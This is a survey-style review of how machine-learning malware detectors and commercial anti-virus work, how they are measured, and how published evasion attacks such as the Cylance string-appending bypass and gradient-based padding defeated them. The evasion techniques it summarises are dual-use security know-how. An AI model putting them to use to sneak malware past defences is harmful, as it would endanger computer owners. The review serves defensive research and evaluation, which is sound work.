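# Robustness of machine-learning malware detectors and commercial anti-virus: whether to harden or replace them

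## How malware detectors work and how they are evaded

Malware is software that harms the owner of the computer it runs on, for example by stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. A malware detector is software that decides whether a program is malicious or benign. Commercial anti-virus, which people buy or receive with their operating system, combines several detectors with blocking, removal and updates. Microsoft reported blocking 4.5 million new malware files a day in 2025 (cited in *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026). Analysts could not read that many files, so vendors increasingly rely on machine-learning models, which learn from labelled examples how malicious programs differ from benign ones.

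An attacker can alter a malicious program so that these models classify it as benign, while its behaviour stays the same. Researchers call such a change an evasion attack. A detector's "robustness" is the degree to which it keeps flagging malware after changes of a stated kind. Whether vendors should improve their detectors or replace them depends in part on how a product reaches its verdict.

### One download, stage by stage

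Vendors keep the inner workings of their anti-virus products secret, so detailed accounts of how one handled a real attack are rare. Microsoft (2017) published one about Windows Defender Antivirus, the product that comes with Windows. At 11:17 on 24 October 2017, a user in St Petersburg whose computer was running Defender downloaded Bad Rabbit, a new piece of ransomware disguised as a Flash player update. For *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) used what vendors have disclosed to build OBELISK, an open imitation of a commercial pipeline, and timed its stages.

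The first stage compares the file with two lists. The allow list holds hashes (short fingerprints computed from a file's contents) of programs known to be benign. The other list holds signatures, which are byte patterns or hashes that identify known malware. A match with either list settles the verdict, and the comparison takes hundredths of a second. This stage is weak against new malware. *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) collected about 2,700 public signature rules and found that they flagged 24% of the malware in one collection and 34% in a later one. The rules also flagged about 0.9% of benign programs, including some ordinary Python installers. Analysts cannot tune that rate as they would a model's, because they can only keep or discard each rule. Vendors' private signatures are presumably better than these public ones,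 but the specific signature for Bad Rabbit came only later.

The next step is static analysis, which judges the file without running it. The model needs numbers as input, so software first converts the file into a list of features, which are numbers that each measure one of its properties. EMBER, a public dataset from 2017 that researchers still use widely, defines eight groups of features: general file information, header fields, imported functions, exported functions, the sections that make up the file, a count of each byte value, a measure of how random the bytes look, and the readable text strings. In OBELISK, extracting these features takes about 0.26 seconds per file. The model, here a large set of decision trees, then turns the features into a score between 0 and 1.

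Static analysis examines a file without running it, so it misses anything that appears only when the file runs. Malware authors routinely compress or encrypt their code so that it unpacks only in memory. Many static features are also only correlated with malice. Saul and colleagues point out that random-looking bytes are more common in malware, but these bytes are not harmful in themselves.

A detector flags a program z when its score f(φ(z)) ≥ τ, where φ(z) is the program's features, f is the model and τ is a threshold. A false negative is malware that scores below τ, and a false positive is a benign program that scores at or above it. Raising τ gives fewer false positives but more false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Vendors worry a great deal about false positives because benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones. Suppose one new file in a thousand is malicious, and a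 detector flags 96% of malware and 1% of benign programs, roughly what the best OBELISK configurations achieve. Among 100,000 files, it will catch 96 of the 100 malicious ones and raise 999 false alarms, about ten for every malicious file it catches.

Defender faced this trade-off with Bad Rabbit. Its local scan found the file suspicious but reached no verdict, so it consulted Microsoft's cloud service. According to Microsoft's documentation, the service first checks metadata about the file's attributes, signer, origin and behavior so far. It often answers within milliseconds, but if it cannot, it may request the file itself. The default wait is 10 seconds, during which the file cannot run, and administrators can extend this to 60. Microsoft's help page *What is a cloud security scan?* says that the files checked this way are usually unfamiliar programs, scripts and macros from the internet.

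In October 2017, Microsoft Defender's metadata models did not score a ransomware file high enough to block it, so Defender locked the file and uploaded it. Within seconds, a neural network estimated the probability of malware at 81.6%. The ransomware was allowed to run because this was below Microsoft's default blocking threshold of 90%.

Customers who switch off the cloud or lose their connection rely on the models stored on the device. AV-Comparatives notes in its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) that an offline product cannot consult the vendor's cloud allow list, so these customers may also get more false alarms.

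After the first infections, Microsoft's service was still performing dynamic analysis, which means running the file in an isolated machine, called a sandbox, and recording what it does. The record includes the files a program creates, the settings it changes and the network connections it opens, and a further model scores it. This evidence raised the score for Bad Rabbit to 90.7%, just over the threshold for blocking. When a customer in Ukraine downloaded the same file at 11:31, Defender blocked it. This was fourteen minutes after the first download, and there had already been nine victims. From then on, the service could block the file by its hash alone, so the result of the slower analysis in effect served as a signature. Microsoft observes that a more aggressive setting could have protected a customer from the start, based on the earlier score of 81.6%. That setting would also have produced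 more false positives during the rest of the year.

Dynamic analysis is slow. OBELISK takes about 8.1 seconds to emulate a program (run it on simulated Windows), some thirty times as long as extracting static features. To save time, Ponte and colleagues tried a scheme with two thresholds on the static score. Files below a small value δ pass as benign, files above 1 − δ count as malware, and only those in between are emulated. Without such a filter, every benign program must be emulated, and the average wait rises to four seconds or more per file, about ten times the wait with filtering. However, the filter lets an attacker avoid emulation by pushing the static score below δ.

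Running a program doesn't reveal everything either. Some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing harmful until it is out. A sandbox also stops after a fixed time, and one run follows only one of the many paths a program might take. Some benign programs also do things that look suspicious. Saul and colleagues tested one apparently suspicious behaviour, changing the computer's internet proxy settings, and found it in 158 of 7,006 benign programs. Researchers differ somewhat on how useful this stage is. Saul and colleagues stress that attackers find behaviour much harder to alter than static features, because the malware still has to do its work. Ponte and colleagues find that their dynamic model is less accurate than their static one. These findings are compatible, since a model may classify programs poorly even when the evidence it uses is hard to fake.

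In the last stage, human analysts examine a small share of files by hand, looking for new threats, new variants and benign programs that the models misclassify. They also write many of the signatures used in the first stage. Their time is the scarcest resource in the pipeline, but Ponte and colleagues left it out of their cost figures because they had no good way to estimate the working days involved. An anti-virus purchase may not include analyst review of the buyer's files. Microsoft, for example, sells expert monitoring as a separate service and advises customers who test its product to run one trial with analysts and one without.

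### Why disguising a program differs from disguising a picture

Most research on fooling machine-learning models developed around images. The attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person doesn't notice, but the model misclassifies it. Researchers usually write this constraint as ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where δ is the change to the pixel values and ε is the maximum size allowed. Many defences, including most that come with a mathematical guarantee, assume this limit.

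*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) explains why the assumption that attackers make only small changes fails for malware. The victim never looks at the file's bytes, and a program that has doubled in size steals passwords just as well as before, so the attacker can change the file as much as they like provided the program still works. A guarantee that covers only small changes therefore offers little protection.

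An attacker who modifies malware must keep it working. One wrong byte in a program's code can stop it from running, whereas one wrong pixel does no harm to a picture. Adding material that the program never uses is easy, and off-the-shelf tools do it automatically, but removing things is harder. To remove a function that the program imports, for instance, an attacker generally needs the source code, which criminals who rent their malware may not have. Gimenez and colleagues base their detector on this difference between adding and removing.

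Much of the older literature skips over a complication, which is that an attacker edits a program but the model scores a list of feature values. The standard treatment, *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), distinguishes the problem space, which contains actual programs, from the feature space, which contains the numbers. A feature-space attack searches for a change δ to the numbers x that makes the model answer "benign", which is a routine optimisation problem. But a list of numbers cannot be run, so carrying out the attack requires a real program whose features are x + δ. The mapping φ from programs to features cannot simply be inverted to find one, because many programs share the same features and some combinations of features belong to no program.

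Pierazzi and colleagues list four things that a study of real program changes should specify:

- which changes the attacker can make automatically;
- which behaviour has to survive, and which tests confirm that it has;
- whether the result would look plausible to a person who inspected it;
- which simple clean-up steps, such as deleting code that never runs, the change has to withstand.

The third item matters even though victims do not inspect bytes, because the analyst at the end of the pipeline does.

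Modifying a real program also changes features the attacker did not mean to change. If an attacker adds a call to a system function, the call needs valid parameters and the program has to import whatever the function depends on, which also affects the features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered program's feature vector is x + δ + η instead of x + δ. The attacker usually cannot compute η in advance, and it may raise or lower the detector's score.

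If no feature-space attack exists within the limits that real programs impose, no problem-space attack exists either. But a successful feature-space attack may not correspond to any working program, unless the attacker can set every relevant feature at will. A feature-space test can therefore show that a detector resists attack, if the researcher sets the limits widely enough, but failing the test does not prove that real malware would evade the detector.

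This is not very reassuring, because Pierazzi and colleagues went on to build working evasive Android apps. They used a dataset of 170,000 apps and made changes only by adding code from benign ones. The resulting apps evaded DREBIN, a well-known research detector, and a hardened version that spreads its reliance over more features. Each app took minutes to produce.

### What the attacker knows, and what time changes

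Any robustness figure depends on a threat model, a description of what the attacker knows, can change and can query. Pierazzi and colleagues use three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the training data, features, learning algorithm and model parameters. One with limited knowledge has some of these, typically the features, and trains a substitute model on data collected elsewhere. One with zero knowledge has no details of the target but can still guess whether the product examines a file's structure or its behaviour.

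Even a commercial product is worth testing against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret can fail all at once. Attackers can also already get part of the secret, since vendors install signatures and static models on customers' machines. Ponte and colleagues measured how much such partial knowledge helps. In the version of OBELISK without filtering, signatures stopped about 75% of evasive files when the attacker did not know the signatures, and about 25% when the attacker did. The higher figure is partly due to chance. In the 2025 study, the same group found that material borrowed from benign programs sometimes happened to trigger a rule, and an attacker who can read the rules avoids that material. An evasion attack designed against a particular defence, as in this case, is called an adaptive attack.

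A detector slowly loses accuracy after it is trained, even when nobody is targeting it specifically, because both malware and benign software change. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) defines concept drift as a change over time in the statistical properties of data, which may be abrupt, gradual or recurring. Malware drifts because malware writers keep finding new weaknesses to exploit and keep reacting to better detectors. Some submit drafts to public scanning services and revise them until no scanner flags them. The usual remedy is to have experts label a selection of new files and retrain the model on them, which takes considerable expert time. Drift and evasion overlap, since disguises that once worked become common in later malware. They still need different tests, because a detector that stays accurate over time may still be evaded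 by an attacker who studies it.

### Cohen's impossibility result

Fred Cohen, who began the formal study of computer viruses, showed in the 1980s that no detector, however good, can be free of error. He used "virus" to mean a program that infects other programs. *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) gives the argument, and *Computer Viruses* (1987), a journal article, presents his wider results.

No procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it is a virus. If such a procedure D existed, someone could write a program, CV, that runs D on CV and then does the opposite of what the result implies. If D classifies CV as a virus, CV infects nothing, so it is not a virus. If D classifies CV as not a virus, CV infects other programs, so it is one. D is wrong in both cases.

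Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. If an infection routine is attached to the end of any harmless program, the result is a virus only if the original program eventually finishes. A perfect virus detector could therefore determine whether any given program ever finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do that. The same reasoning applies to almost any other definition of malicious behaviour.

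The theorem rules out a detector that always answers and is right about every possible program. It does not make anti-virus software futile, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. A detector can still be right nearly all the time, or it can catch every virus if its owner accepts false positives, in the extreme case by flagging every program. Cohen wrote that any particular virus can be detected by some scheme, but also that some virus can evade any given scheme, which fairly describes the four decades that followed. He also proposed thresholds on suspicious activity to trade false positives against missed viruses, and foresaw that attackers who learned the threshold would stay below it.

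Evans mentions that a computer can limit what a program can do instead of classifying it, for example by sending the program's changes to a temporary copy of the files. The theorem does not rule this out, but it is difficult to block the harmful changes without blocking the useful ones.

### The claim that detectors should be robust by design

*Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018) gives an early version of the argument for built-in robustness. Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked MalConv, a neural network that learns its own features from a file's raw bytes. At the time, this looked like a promising way to save experts the labour of choosing features by hand. They rebuilt the network and took 200 malicious files held out of its training. To each file they added bytes that don't affect how the program runs, choosing them with the network's gradients, which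 show how the score responds to each change. With changes to less than 1% of the bytes that the network takes in, 60% of the files evaded it. Random additions of the same size had very little effect.

They concluded from this that a learning algorithm uses whatever features separate the two classes in its training data. It cannot distinguish features that an attacker can easily alter from those that are hard to change, and it will not rely on the hard-to-change ones unless its designers make it do so. They therefore call robustness against determined attackers "a crucial design characteristic".

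The experiment alone supports a narrower claim. It tested one research network, with no signatures, sandbox or cloud service to back it up, against an attacker who knew the network perfectly. The rebuilt network caught only about 85% of unaltered malware on average, with large swings between training runs. It also had fewer training files and a shorter input than the original, which may have made evasion easier. However, the researchers used only one simple kind of change and expected others to work better. They called their evidence preliminary. The reasoning about which signs are easy or hard for an attacker to change is stronger than the experiment, since it applies to any detector that learns from examples, and the later Android attack by Pierazzi and colleagues fits it well.

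One way to make a detector more robust is to harden it, which means keeping its basic design and either retraining it on evasive examples or adding checks around it. Kolosnjaji and colleagues suggested such retraining when they spoke of supplying proper training examples. They also suggested building in knowledge of what an attacker can alter, which points to a second option, redesigning the detector. Gimenez and colleagues do this by choosing features that an attacker can only increase and using a model whose score cannot fall when a feature rises, so additions never help the attacker. A vendor can redesign one component this way and leave the rest of the product unchanged. Microsoft already lists "adversary-hardened monotonic models" among the engines in its cloud service.

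The third option is to depend less on detection. Microsoft notes in its account of Bad Rabbit that the file would not have run on Windows 10 S, which accepts programs only from Microsoft's own store. It would not have mattered that the model's score of 81.6% fell below the 90% threshold for blocking. The store-only rule would also have blocked every legitimate program from elsewhere.

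## How the robustness of a detector is measured

A robustness figure is hard to interpret without the detector's false positive rate. The detector described earlier flags 96% of malware and 1% of benign programs. If it scans 1,000,000 files, of which 1,000 are malicious, it raises 960 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are correct. At a threshold that flags only 0.1% of benign programs, it would raise 999 false alarms but miss more malware. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) note in *EMBER2024* that many malware detection tasks need a false positive rate below 0.1%.

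A low threshold can make a weak detector look robust, because the detector flags more files of every kind, including disguised malware. To compare detectors fairly, researchers set each threshold so that all of them have the same false positive rate, often 1%, and then count how much disguised malware each one flags.

Many studies report an F1 score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines the detection rate R with the precision P, the share of alarms that are right. Precision, and therefore F1, depends heavily on how common malware is in the test set. The detector above has a precision of 99% and an F1 score of 0.97 on a test set that is half malware, but an F1 score of only 0.16 on the million files.

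### Attack strength and the worst case

Robustness also depends on how much the attacker changes the file. A test at a single attack strength does not show whether a detector fails after a tiny change or only once the file has doubled in size. Researchers therefore repeat the test at increasing strengths and plot the results as a curve. For Windows programs, the strength ε is usually the number of bytes the attacker replaces or adds, and DR(ε) is the share of malware that the detector still flags after a change of that size. The curve starts at the detection rate for unaltered malware and normally falls as ε grows.

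The number of bytes an attacker changes is easy to count but is a poor guide to the attacker's effort, because adding unused material takes little work. The number of times the attacker can query the detector may limit the attacker more, so a careful study also reports it.

An attacker can also try more than one method. Suppose two attacks each evade a detector on 30% of files. The average detection rate is 70%, but if the attacks succeed on different files, an attacker who tries both will get 60% of the files through. The worst-case detection rate counts a file as detected only if the detector flags every altered version of it:

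W = (1/n) Σᵢ minₐ D(a(xᵢ))

Here n is the number of malicious files, a(xᵢ) is file xᵢ after attack a, and D is 1 if the detector flags the result and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, W is 40%. This figure assumes that the attacker can find out which version works, for instance by trying each one on their own copy of the product.

Even W is only an upper bound on robustness, because it covers only the attacks on the researchers' list, and adding another attack can lower it but never raise it. For example, a defence that strips out one kind of added content will do well in a test that uses only that kind. Researchers therefore have to test a defence against adaptive attacks, but many evaluations don't do this. Rullo (2026) points out in *Phantomware* that studies of detectors retrained on evasive files have used the same attack strategies for training and testing, so it is unclear how well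 those detectors resist other attacks.

### EXE-Bench

Until recently, nobody could rank Windows malware detectors from the published results, because each study used its own files, thresholds and attacks. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) compares 30 static detectors trained on the same data, about 750,000 programs from the original EMBER collection of 2017. One detector applies decision trees to the EMBER features. Five are neural networks that learn from a file's raw bytes, including one that treats the file as a picture. The other 24 are certified versions of four of these networks, meaning that each has a proof that changes within a stated limit cannot alter its verdict.

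Each detector received four scores between 0 and 1:

- initial accuracy, the F1 score on a random tenth of the EMBER files, which the researchers had kept out of training;
- accuracy over time, the average F1 score on files dated from 2019 to 2022, with more weight for periods that contain more files;
- robustness, the area under the curve DR(ε), divided by the largest area possible;
- speed, calculated as e^(−t), where t is the average time in seconds to classify a file without a graphics card.

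The overall score is the unweighted average of the four scores. For the robustness score, the researchers altered 5,000 programs using three classes of attack, which overwrote part of the header, inserted content between the file's parts, or added data from benign programs. The changes ranged from small edits to several megabytes. The attacker could see the detector's answers but not its inner workings, and could make at most 500 queries per file.

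| Detector | Average | Initial accuracy | Over time | Robustness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| BBDNN, a network that reads 100 KB of each file | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| BBDNN, highest-ranked certified version | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| MalConv, a network that reads 2 MB of each file | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
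| MalConv, highest-ranked certified version | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| ResNet18, which treats the file as a picture | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 |

A detector's initial accuracy is almost no guide to its robustness. MalConv, the network that Kolosnjaji and colleagues attacked in 2018, and the decision trees both score 0.99 on ordinary files, but MalConv scores only 0.18 for robustness, while the decision trees score 0.80. The picture-based network has an initial accuracy of 0.97, but even the weakest attacks defeat it.

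Most certified detectors rank low. Two certified versions of BBDNN come third and fourth, but the other 22 certified detectors average below 0.70. Certification also made the two better networks less robust in this test. Plain BBDNN scores 0.79 for robustness, while its six certified versions score between 0.45 and 0.62. Ponte and colleagues suggest this happens because certified detectors take a majority vote over many partial views of a file. When an attacker adds enough material from benign programs, many of those views look benign. The proofs of robustness still hold because they cover only small changes.

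The researchers conclude that features chosen by experts still beat learning from raw bytes, but only one of the 30 detectors uses such features. That detector is also the only one built from decision trees, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the features from the effect of the decision trees. BBDNN's high robustness may be partly due to its reading at most 100 KB of each file. The researchers acknowledge that much of the added content fell outside that window, and an attack adapted to BBDNN would have taken this limit into account.

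The robustness score is lenient in two ways. First, it pools all the altered files, including those that failed to evade the detector they targeted, so it is closer to an average than to a worst case. Second, because the curve's axis extends to several megabytes, edits of a few kilobytes add almost nothing to the area. A detector could fail against every small edit and still score well if it caught heavily padded files.

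The certified detectors are especially hard to judge. The researchers tested them only on files altered to evade other detectors, because attacking them directly would have taken too much computing power. This favours the certified detectors, but some of them may have been hurt because the researchers shortened their input to fit the available memory. The researchers also left the certified detectors' thresholds unchanged, because changing them might have invalidated the proofs. The certified detectors therefore do not share the others' 1% false positive rate, so their robustness scores are not strictly comparable.

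Speed strongly affects the ranking. A detector that takes three seconds per file scores 0.05 for speed and so loses nearly a quarter of the possible total. Without the speed score, one certified version of BBDNN rises from 22nd place to 4th, although the top three stay the same. Three seconds may be too slow for a laptop that checks every file, but Microsoft Defender already holds some unfamiliar files for up to ten seconds while its cloud service examines them. The researchers' online tool lets users choose their own weights.

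The most important gap in EXE-Bench is its choice of detectors. Ponte and colleagues left out adversarial training, in which a model learns from evasive examples, because it would have taken too long. The 30 detectors also include no monotone detector like the one Gimenez and colleagues propose, whose score cannot fall when a feature's value rises. EXE-Bench therefore provides good evidence that accurate detectors can be fragile, but little evidence about the main ways of making them more robust.

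### Accuracy over time

EXE-Bench's initial accuracy scores come from a random split of the 2017 files, which means that some of the training files are newer than some of the test files. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much this can flatter a detector. Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts relatives of most test files into the training set, whereas a detector in use regularly meets families that did not exist when the vendor trained it. They proposed three rules for a fair test:

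- every training file must be older than every test file;
- the benign and malicious files in each test period must date from the same period;
- the test set must contain a realistic share of malware.

The second rule is needed because a model can score well by learning to recognise old programs, for example by their lack of recently introduced system functions, if the malware in a collection is older than the benign programs.

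Pendlebury and colleagues tested two Android detectors on about 130,000 apps, 10% of them malicious. When they split the apps randomly into training and test sets, DREBIN had an F1 score of 0.91 and MaMaDroid had 0.83. When they trained both detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next two years, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. The share of malware in the test set sometimes mattered even more. A version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 when malware made up 10% of the test set and 0.96 when it made up 90%.

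The length of the test can also change the conclusion. In *TESSERACT*, an extended version of the study, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) tested DREBIN and a deep neural network with the same features on four years of new apps. Over the first two years, the neural network had a slightly higher average F1 score, 0.64 against 0.61. Over all four years, the two were almost equal, at 0.49 and 0.50.

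Windows malware seems to drift more slowly. Kan and colleagues trained decision trees on three months of EMBER data from early 2017 and tested them on the following 21 months, with an average F1 score of 0.80. Much of the decline came at the start of 2018, and EMBER's creators had deliberately chosen harder malware for that year, so some of the apparent drift comes from that choice. The malware may also have been unusually easy to recognise, because the researchers included only files that at least 40 anti-virus products had flagged.

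The newer EMBER2024 collection contains 3.2 million files that first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 anti-virus products, between September 2023 and December 2024. Files from the first 52 weeks are used for training, and files from the last 12 for testing. Joyce and colleagues trained a standard decision-tree model, which detected 94.48% of the malware in the test files at a 1% false positive rate. They conclude that such models can withstand several weeks of drift. Over longer periods, the decline is noticeable but modest. In *AsmRAG* (2026), which presents a rival detector, the F1 score of an EMBER model falls from 0.948 on files from mid-2023 to 0.905 on files from the second half of 2024.

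Averages can hide poor performance on particular kinds of malware. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) therefore tracks drift in six families separately. It trains a new decision tree for each two-month period and compares the tree's rules with earlier ones. EMBER2024 includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that no product on VirusTotal flagged at first. On ordinary test files, the model scores a random malicious file higher than a random benign one 99.7% of the time. With the challenge set, this falls to 95.4%, so the model puts the pair in the wrong order about fifteen times as often. It also does worse on 75 malware families absent from its training data.

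The challenge set is probably the closest thing in a large public collection to malware that attackers have successfully disguised, but its labels come from anti-virus products. A file is labelled malicious if at least five unrelated products flag it on a later scan, and benign if none does. Any malware in the collection that every product still misses would therefore be labelled benign.

The files are also hard to date. EXE-Bench sorts its later files by the compile timestamp, a field in a Windows program that should record when its author built it, but authors can set this field to anything. In *Trouble With Time*, Raff and Kapoor (2026) compared the timestamp of each EMBER2024 file with the date the file first reached VirusTotal. In the test set, only 26% of timestamps fell within 90 days of that date. Sorting by timestamp puts a pair of files in the right order 53% of the time, barely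 better than chance. Benign programs often have wrong timestamps too, sometimes because of how developers build them.

This weakens EXE-Bench's scores for accuracy over time, but they still have some value. Its files span more than three years, whereas Raff and Kapoor tried to order files from a 12-week period, and Ponte and colleagues discarded implausible dates. They also had no good alternative, because VirusTotal had records for only a third of the files, and 45% of those records were dated after the collection was complete. Another weakness is that 43% of the dated files fall in the last of the ten periods, so the score largely reflects how well a detector trained on 2017 data handles files from early 2022.

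### What commercial tests measure

Buyers of anti-virus cannot run experiments like these, so they rely on test laboratories, which examine whole products instead of single models. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian laboratory, exposes products to threats active on the internet at the time. For its *Consumer Real-World Protection Test July-October 2025* (2025), it tested 19 products and lowered the awards of those that raised too many false alarms. The vendors included Microsoft, McAfee, Bitdefender and Trend Micro, according to *AV-Comparatives* (2025), a notice from AMTSO, the industry's testing-standards body. Checking for false alarms also keeps vendors from tuning their products just to do well in tests, according to AV-Comparatives' *False Alarm Test September 2025* (2025).

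A second type of test imitates targeted attacks. For AV-Comparatives' *Advanced Threat Protection Test 2025* (2025), testers built 15 attacks by hand and disguised many of them with encryption or other methods of avoiding detection. A product failed against an attack if the attacker gained stable remote control of the computer. Bitdefender and ESET stopped all 15 attacks; Avast, AVG, G Data, Kaspersky and Norton each stopped 13; and Avira stopped 12. None of the products blocked the legitimate activities that the testers tried.

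These scores probably overstate how well the average product would do. Vendors could opt out before the test began, and Microsoft, McAfee and all the others in the main consumer series except these eight did so. The eight results are also not independent, because AVG and Norton are rebranded versions of Avast, and G Data uses Bitdefender's engine. With only 15 attacks, a two-point gap is weak evidence that one product is better than another. AMTSO lists six vendors for the business version of the test: Avast, Bitdefender, CrowdStrike, ESET, Kaspersky and NetSecurity.

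AV-TEST, a German laboratory, runs a similar test. *ATP test for stealthy malware lurking on Windows systems* (Selinger, 2025) describes a round with 21 consumer and business products, in which the laboratory recorded the point at which each product intervened. SE Labs, a British laboratory, tests products against both everyday threats and targeted attacks, and also scores how they treat legitimate software.

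In its ATT&CK Evaluations, MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, re-enacts the documented methods of known attack groups and records which steps each product detects or blocks. It does not rank the products, and in 2025 it gave more weight to alerts that are accurate and useful to analysts. The number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. CrowdStrike, ESET, Sophos and Trend Micro stayed, while Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025).

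SentinelOne (2025) said it wanted to put its engineers' time elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks gave a similar reason and noted that its product had detected 100% of the attack techniques in the previous two rounds. A Forrester analyst quoted by SecurityWeek warned that vendors who advertise 100% are probably showing only their best results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a contest.

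None of these programmes appears to test adaptive evasion. The targeted attacks use disguises, and some would count as evasion attacks, but every product faces the same prepared set. When a product blocks an attack, the testers do not study the product and revise the attack until it gets through. AV-Comparatives says it would change its methods during a test only if a product seemed to be adapting to the test. The labour required is probably one obstacle, since AV-Comparatives already has to run its 15 attacks by hand.

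In their study of layered detectors, Ponte and colleagues also criticize public product comparisons for reporting detection rates and false positives but leaving out robustness. They say that researchers have had only one way to test a complete product, which is to design files that evade a single model of their own and then check whether the product misses them too.

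## Tests against commercial anti-virus and layered detectors

As vendors often argue, an attack that defeats a research model may fail against a commercial product, which can also use signatures, behaviour monitoring and a cloud service. Researchers have tested this since 2018 by altering malware and counting how many of the altered files commercial products miss, and more recently by building their own layered detector.

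### Learned models compared with older products

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, compared two learned models with four commercial anti-virus products. The models were MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and an n-gram model, which scores a file by the short byte sequences it contains. The researchers trained both on about 2 million files. They avoided products advertised as mainly machine learning, and left the four unnamed because their licences forbid naming them in a published comparison. They also switched off any cloud feature that could upload their files.

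In one test, a program applied up to ten random changes to each of 1,000 malicious files without affecting what the malware did. The weakest anti-virus product missed 783 files that it had previously detected, and the two strongest missed 130 and 215. The n-gram model missed 3 and MalConv missed 20. In another test, Fleshman and colleagues overwrote up to 2 KB of each of 40,000 malicious files, choosing the part that mattered most to the n-gram model. The products again lost accuracy, while the learned models lost very little. The overwriting may have destroyed some of the malicious code, so some of the misses may not have been real failures. Fleshman and colleagues suggest that a signature depends on a few specific places in a file, while the learned models use evidence from all over it.

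MalConv did much worse in the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues described earlier, but that attacker had complete knowledge of the network and this one had none.

The learned models also had an easier task because they flagged 7.9% and 9.3% of benign programs. Two of the products flagged only 0.6% and 1.5%, but they missed 35% and 20% of unaltered malware. Different false positive rates can't explain the whole gap, though, because the product that missed 783 files flagged 5.7% of benign programs, more than the product that missed 130 did.

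The learned models had more trouble with other changes, such as packing (compressing) the test files. They still caught at least 92% of packed malware, but they also flagged 25% and 32% of packed benign programs. Most of the packed files in their training data were malicious, so they had partly learned to treat packing itself as a sign of malware. Packing also lowered one product's detection rate from 99.5% to 60.8%.

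Fleshman and colleagues also hid malicious code inside 13,560 benign programs. Nearly every detector missed nearly all of these, and the best product changed its verdict to malicious for only 22%. An n-gram model trained on examples of the technique recognised it with 97.6% accuracy, so the original models could have learned to detect it but lacked examples. The researchers concede that a vendor may be able to write a signature for a new technique before it can collect training data.

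### Attacks on vendors' own models

The products in that comparison were mostly old-fashioned, but a year later two researchers in Sydney attacked one built around a neural network. Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how they studied CylancePROTECT. BlackBerry installed the product's model on customers' machines, so anyone with a copy could examine it. The researchers had little experience with machine learning, and the project took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*.

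The model used about 7,000 features, but this did not protect it from evasion because many of them depended on the text strings in a file, which are easy to change. Text typical of one popular benign program pushed the score strongly towards "benign". When the researchers added such text to malware and changed nothing else, the product accepted all ten of the most common malware programs of May 2019 and 88.5% of a larger set of 384 malicious files.

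The researchers suspected that the weakness came from an attempt to fix false positives. The product had a short list of exceptions for programs that the main model had misclassified, and the benign program was on it. They guessed that the developers had later retrained the model to classify such programs correctly, and that it then gave too much weight to their text.

BlackBerry (2019) replied that the technique bypassed only one anti-malware component, in certain circumstances, and that the product also had memory defence and script control. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the success rate in BlackBerry's internal tests as 50%, which is still high for such a simple change. The researchers had also run some of the altered programs on machines with the product installed, and none were stopped. This is stronger evidence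 than a test of the model alone, although they don't report running all 384 files.

BlackBerry corrected the model in its cloud service within three days and promised an update for customers' machines. It added checks for manipulated features, changed the model to detect when a few features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. It then asked SE Labs, the British test laboratory, to try the original technique and some others on the new version. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the product detected every altered file, but does not give the number of files or the false positive rate. The day after that announcement, Skylight Cyber reported that the attack still worked on the home edition.

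Kaspersky researchers tried a similar attack on a neural network they built to resemble the static model in their product. They trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious. With the threshold set to flag only one benign file in 100,000, it detected about 60% of malware. An attacker with perfect knowledge could make it miss about 89% of the malicious files.

Keeping the model on the company's servers would not have helped much. Kaspersky's researchers trained substitute models on verdicts from either the original model or the full product, and attacks designed against the substitutes worked about as well on the original. They needed only the ability to scan files and access to the features, which software on the customer's machine computes.

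Unlike Cylance's model, Kaspersky's had no single weak point. Adding the same material to every file removed only 17% of detections, and choosing from several standard additions removed 25–30%. Removing 89% required a separate attack on each file. Kaspersky calculated this attack on feature values, within limits meant to match what a real file allows, so some of the altered files might be hard to build.

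Kaspersky also tried several defences. Training a second network on the scores of the first did not help, and neither did adding random noise to the training data. A third method scored each file repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off, since evasive files tend to get less stable scores. It caught half of the evasive files but also mistook about 10% of the original malicious files for evasive ones.

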